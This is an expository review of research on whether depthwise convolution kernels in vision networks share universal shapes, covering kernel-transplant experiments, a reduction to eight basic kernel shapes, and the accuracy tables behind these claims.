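Standard kernels do have a common structure, but it shows only in the statistics. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained a VGG network on ImageNet with its kernels enlarged to 7×7. They wrote each kernel in a layer as a list k of 49 weights and computed the covariance

$$C = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} k_n k_n^{\top},$$

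where N is the number of kernels. The leading eigenvectors of C are the patterns that contribute most to the layer's kernels. From the second layer upwards, these patterns were nearly the same at every depth, and the layers differed mainly in how much each pattern contributed. Similar patterns appeared with 3×3 and 5×5 kernels, with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and even when the network learned random labels for ImageNet photographs.

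The result with random labels indicates that a network can develop these patterns without learning anything true about dogs or cars, so finding them in two networks is not evidence that both have learned about the same objects.

Guth and Ménard also compared the weights that mix channels. Because channels don't correspond between networks, they first looked for the rotation A that best maps one network's activations φ(x) onto the other's, φ′(x). If φ′(x) = Aφ(x), then a unit with incoming weights w in the first network has a counterpart with weights Aw in the second, because

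$$\langle Aw, \, A\phi(x) \rangle = \langle w, \, \phi(x) \rangle.$$

After this alignment, the main directions of the channel weights were similar across natural-image datasets well beyond the first few layers, though less similar than the spatial patterns. Because A can be any rotation, the similarity is between populations of units rather than single units.

### Transplanting only the kernels

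In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee and colleagues propose that some sets of kernels are general for visual data, and that depthwise layers tend to converge on them whatever the dataset, task or architecture. Their main test used Yosinski and colleagues' division of ImageNet into man-made and natural classes. They trained a ConvNeXt-Tiny, which has 18 depthwise layers, on the man-made classes. Then they copied the kernels of its first n depthwise layers into a new network, froze them and trained all the other weights on the natural classes.

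Accuracy didn't fall noticeably at any depth, even with the kernels of all 18 layers transplanted. Two harsher versions did little more damage:

| Kernels in the new network | Accuracy on natural classes |
|---|---|
| Learned on the natural classes | 86.9% |
| Transplanted into the same layers | 86.9% |
| Transplanted and shuffled across layers | 86.2% |
| Only those of the first three layers, repeated throughout | 86.9% |

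The last row is the strongest evidence that late layers don't need a special kind of kernel. If they did, a network whose late layers had only early kernels should have done worse. Shuffling lowered the score by 0.7 points, perhaps because it also put late kernels into early layers.

The other transplants used the smaller ConvNeXt-Femto and seven datasets. For each target dataset, Babaiee and colleagues included a selffer network, which kept frozen kernels from an earlier run on that same dataset. These are the results for Oxford Pets, a set of photographs of cat and dog breeds:

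| Source of the frozen kernels | Training images in the source | Accuracy on Pets |
|---|---|---|
| None (all weights learned on Pets) | – | 36.3% |
| Pets (selffer) | 4,000 | 52.4% |
| Flowers | 2,000 | 45.2% |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 5,000 | 60.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 56.8% |
| Sketches | 50,000 | 63.9% |
| Food-101 | 75,000 | 61.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.2 million | 56.0% |

Kernels learned on close-ups of food raised accuracy on pets by 9.5 points over the selffer network. When Babaiee and colleagues transplanted the food kernels layer by layer, accuracy rose until about the eighth layer and then stayed level, whereas AlexNet's accuracy had fallen with depth.

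They attribute the results to the size of the source dataset, arguing that larger datasets give more general kernels whatever the images show. This is broadly true across their datasets, but the Pets results don't follow dataset size closely. Kernels from ImageNet did worse there than kernels from sketches, and kernels from STL-10 did better than those from CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many images.

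In the selffer case, freezing kernels that the network had already learned from the same pet photographs raised accuracy by 16 points, even though the network saw no new images. With so few photographs, much of the benefit seems to come from starting with trained kernels rather than from the content of the source dataset.

Kernels also worked across architectures. The Femto network reached 67.0% on Pets with kernels from an ImageNet-trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, and between 58.8% and 63.3% with kernels from three sizes of ImageNet-trained HorNet, a design with quite different blocks. Kernels from a HorNet trained on food gave 55.5%, which is above the selffer network but below the 61.9% reached with kernels from a Femto network trained on food.

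This is weaker evidence about late kernels than it may seem. When the source network was larger, Babaiee and colleagues filled the Femto network with kernels from the start of the source's list. ConvNeXt-Tiny has more than twice as many kernels as the Femto network needs, so none of the transferred kernels came from its last layers.

### From 49,632 kernels to eight

If the same kernel shapes recur everywhere, a few might be able to replace all the rest. To find them, Babaiee and colleagues again trained an autoencoder to compress each 7×7 kernel to one number, and took the kernels at 50 evenly spaced points along that number's range as candidates. They then replaced every kernel in a trained network with the candidate x that matched it most closely after scaling and shifting (ax + b).

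The fit has a simple solution. Let $\hat{x}$ be the candidate after subtracting its average and scaling it to length 1, and let y be the trained kernel. The best approximation is

$$\tilde{y} = a\hat{x} + b, \qquad a = \langle \hat{x}, y \rangle, \qquad b = \bar{y},$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average weight of y. For a kernel of only three weights, take the candidate (-1, 0, 1) and the trained kernel (1, 2, 5). Then $\hat{x}$ = (-0.71, 0, 0.71), a = 2.83 and b = 2.67, which gives (0.67, 2.67, 4.67).

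Adding the shift b to all 49 weights adds a uniform blur of the whole window to the output. Each new kernel mixes one candidate with this blur in its own proportions, so a network with eight candidates can have thousands of different kernels built from eight basic shapes.

To reduce the 50 candidates, Babaiee and colleagues measured the accuracy of a ConvNeXtV2-Tiny with each one removed separately, then discarded the one whose removal lowered accuracy least. They repeated this until none were left. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten remained and fell sharply below eight. They then took the best ten, added four similar candidates around each, and ran the search again, which gave the final eight. A search on a smaller ConvNeXtV2 found a similar set.

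The table shows ImageNet accuracy after the replacement, with no retraining:

| Candidates | ConvNeXtV2-Tiny (6,624 kernels) | ConvNeXtV2-Huge (49,632 kernels) | HorNet-Tiny (11,488 kernels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kernels | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50, evenly spaced | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 25, evenly spaced | 66.9% | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| 10, evenly spaced | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| 8, from the search | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
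| 8, random | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The largest network lost only 3.5 points, and the eight shapes also worked in HorNet, which the search did not include. This is good evidence that most trained kernels in these networks are close to one of a few shapes.

Babaiee and colleagues also cite the collapse with random kernels, but that is a weak test. Ten evenly spaced candidates, all with realistic shapes, did almost as badly as random kernels in the two ConvNeXt networks. A trained network can apparently fail when one common shape is missing, so the collapse doesn't show how useful random kernels would be to a network that could adapt to them.

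### What the eight kernels compute

Four of the eight kernels subtract one neighbouring value from another. Two more are smoothed edge detectors, with weights near 0.5 and -0.5 on either side of the centre, much like the (-1, 0, 1) kernel. The other two have a central weight above 0.9 and only small weights elsewhere, so one slightly sharpens the feature map and the other slightly blurs it. A small network designed in *Efficient CNN Architecture Design Guided by Visualization* (2022) had used a similar set of eight fixed kernels, made up of six edge detectors and two Gaussian blurs.

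*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* counts how many kernels of a trained ConvNeXtV2-Tiny are closest to an idealised version of each shape:

| Shape | Kernels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between neighbours (four kernels) | 674 | 10% |
| Smoothed edge (two kernels) | 859 | 13% |
| Slight sharpening | 915 | 14% |
| Slight blur | 4,176 | 63% |

More than three-quarters of the kernels thus fall into the two types dominated by the centre. The trained versions vary in width and in their shift b, but many probably do little more than pass on the value at their own position. Such kernels would work at any depth of any network, which may be why shuffling them did so little harm.

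The idealised versions come from scale-space theory, which studies images at different levels of blur and singles out the Gaussian as the natural way to blur them. Writing $T_\sigma$ for a Gaussian of width σ adapted to a pixel grid, the model of the blur is $T_\sigma$ itself and that of the horizontal edge kernel is

$$\frac{T_\sigma(x+1, y) - T_\sigma(x-1, y)}{2}.$$

The other kernels have similar formulas, and the widths that fit best are only about 0.5 to 1.1 pixels.

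When *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* swapped these formulas into a trained ConvNeXtV2-Tiny without retraining, accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 76.7% for the eight learned shapes. Training the other weights with the kernels frozen removed nearly all of the difference. Average accuracy over three runs was then 82.5% with the formulas, 82.7% with the eight learned shapes and 82.8% with ordinary trainable kernels. A trained network evidently relies on the exact shape of the kernels it was trained with, but another network can learn to use slightly different ones about as well.

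In these runs, each channel received the type of kernel that best fitted it in a fully trained network, and the other weights came from a pretrained network. The runs show that simple formulas can replace learned kernel shapes, but not how much the kernels' placement and the pretrained weights contributed to the results.

### The weights that were free to change

Babaiee and colleagues present their transplants as a challenge to Yosinski and colleagues' conclusion that deep filters are specialised, but the two experiments froze different things. In Yosinski and colleagues' 2014 experiment, a frozen layer kept both its kernels and its way of combining channels. In the ConvNeXt transplants, every layer, even those with transplanted kernels, could relearn how to combine its channels.

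Most of a ConvNeXt block's weights are in that trainable part. A block with C channels has one 7×7 kernel for each, or 49C weights. Its two pointwise layers expand the C channels to 4C and reduce them to C again, which takes 4C² + 4C² = 8C² weights. The kernels' share is therefore

$$\frac{49C}{49C + 8C^2} = \frac{49}{49 + 8C},$$

which is 6% in the first blocks, where C = 96, and 0.8% in the last ones, where C = 768. The share that the transplants froze was smallest in the late layers, where the 2014 results had pointed to specialisation.

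Kernels can be general at every depth even as units become more specialised. *Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (2019) applied Network Dissection to late layers of a ResNet-26 built from depthwise and pointwise layers. Units in the depthwise layers matched objects and their parts, while units in the pointwise layers matched only textures. A depthwise kernel can't recognise an object by comparing a few neighbouring values in one channel, so most of that selectivity must come from the channel it receives. For example, if a kernel slightly blurs a channel that marks dogs' heads, the output still marks dogs' heads.

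The natural next test is to transplant the pointwise layers instead. Babaiee and colleagues did this with the Femto network, and the selffer results show why it settled little:

| Dataset | Trained normally | Own kernels frozen | Own pointwise layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 | 87.6% | 87.3% | 63.6% |
| Sketches | 66.6% | 66.6% | 47.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.9% | 97.1% | 87.7% |
| STL-10 | 80.4% | 82.7% | 70.5% |
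| Flowers | 66.0% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Pets | 36.3% | 52.4% | 43.6% |

A network with its own pointwise layers did 9 to 24 points worse than a normal one on every dataset except Pets. Its learned kernels were also noisier than usual. Babaiee and colleagues suggest fragile co-adaptation as the cause and accept that the drops in performance don't prove that pointwise layers are specialised.

Freezing the pointwise layers also leaves far fewer weights free to adapt than freezing the kernels does, so the two right-hand columns don't fairly compare how general each kind of layer is. A transplant that freezes both kinds is closer to the 2014 experiment. The ResNet-50 rerun did that with standard layers, and accuracy fell somewhat.

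### Training with random or predefined kernels

Transplanted kernels might do well because they are useful everywhere, or because a network that can retrain its channel mixing does well with almost any kernels. Training the same network with frozen random kernels would help distinguish these explanations. If that network also reached 86.9% on the natural classes, the transplant results would not be evidence about what the kernels had learned.

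Babaiee and colleagues did not run this control, and they got the 0.1% result with eight random kernels without retraining. Gavrikov and Keuper found in 2023 that most networks that could combine random kernels through 1×1 layers came close to normal accuracy, and they suspected that some architectures could fully match it.

Random kernels may work less well in ConvNeXt. Building a 7×7 kernel can take 49 random ones, compared with nine for a 3×3 kernel. A depthwise layer also applies only one kernel to each channel, so the network would need the same information in many channels to combine random kernels into a useful one.

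The transplants between small datasets give some indirect evidence that kernels matter in ConvNeXt. When Babaiee and colleagues gave a Femto network kernels learned on Pets and trained the rest on Food-101, accuracy was 9.1 points lower than with Food-101's own kernels. Retraining the channel mixing couldn't make up for kernels learned from only a few thousand photographs. Arbitrary kernels therefore probably would not have done as well on the natural classes as the kernels learned from the man-made ones.

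Predefined kernels are a different kind of control because they contain nothing learned from the source classes. Guth and Ménard built a network that applies a frozen set of their shared spatial patterns to every channel and learns only the channel mixing. It recovered most of the usual performance. Babaiee and colleagues trained networks with their eight shapes frozen, apart from a learnable bias. ConvNeXtV2-Tiny reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for normal training and 82.9% for normal training after extensive pretraining. HorNet-Tiny reached 81.8%, compared with 82.3% for normal training.

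On Pets, the Femto network reached 66.4% accuracy with the eight shapes, about 10 points more than with the full set of kernels from an ImageNet network. The full set includes detail that the eight shapes leave out, and on this small dataset that detail lowered accuracy. A run with frozen random kernels would separate the gain due to the shapes from the gain due to having fewer weights to learn from 3,680 photographs.
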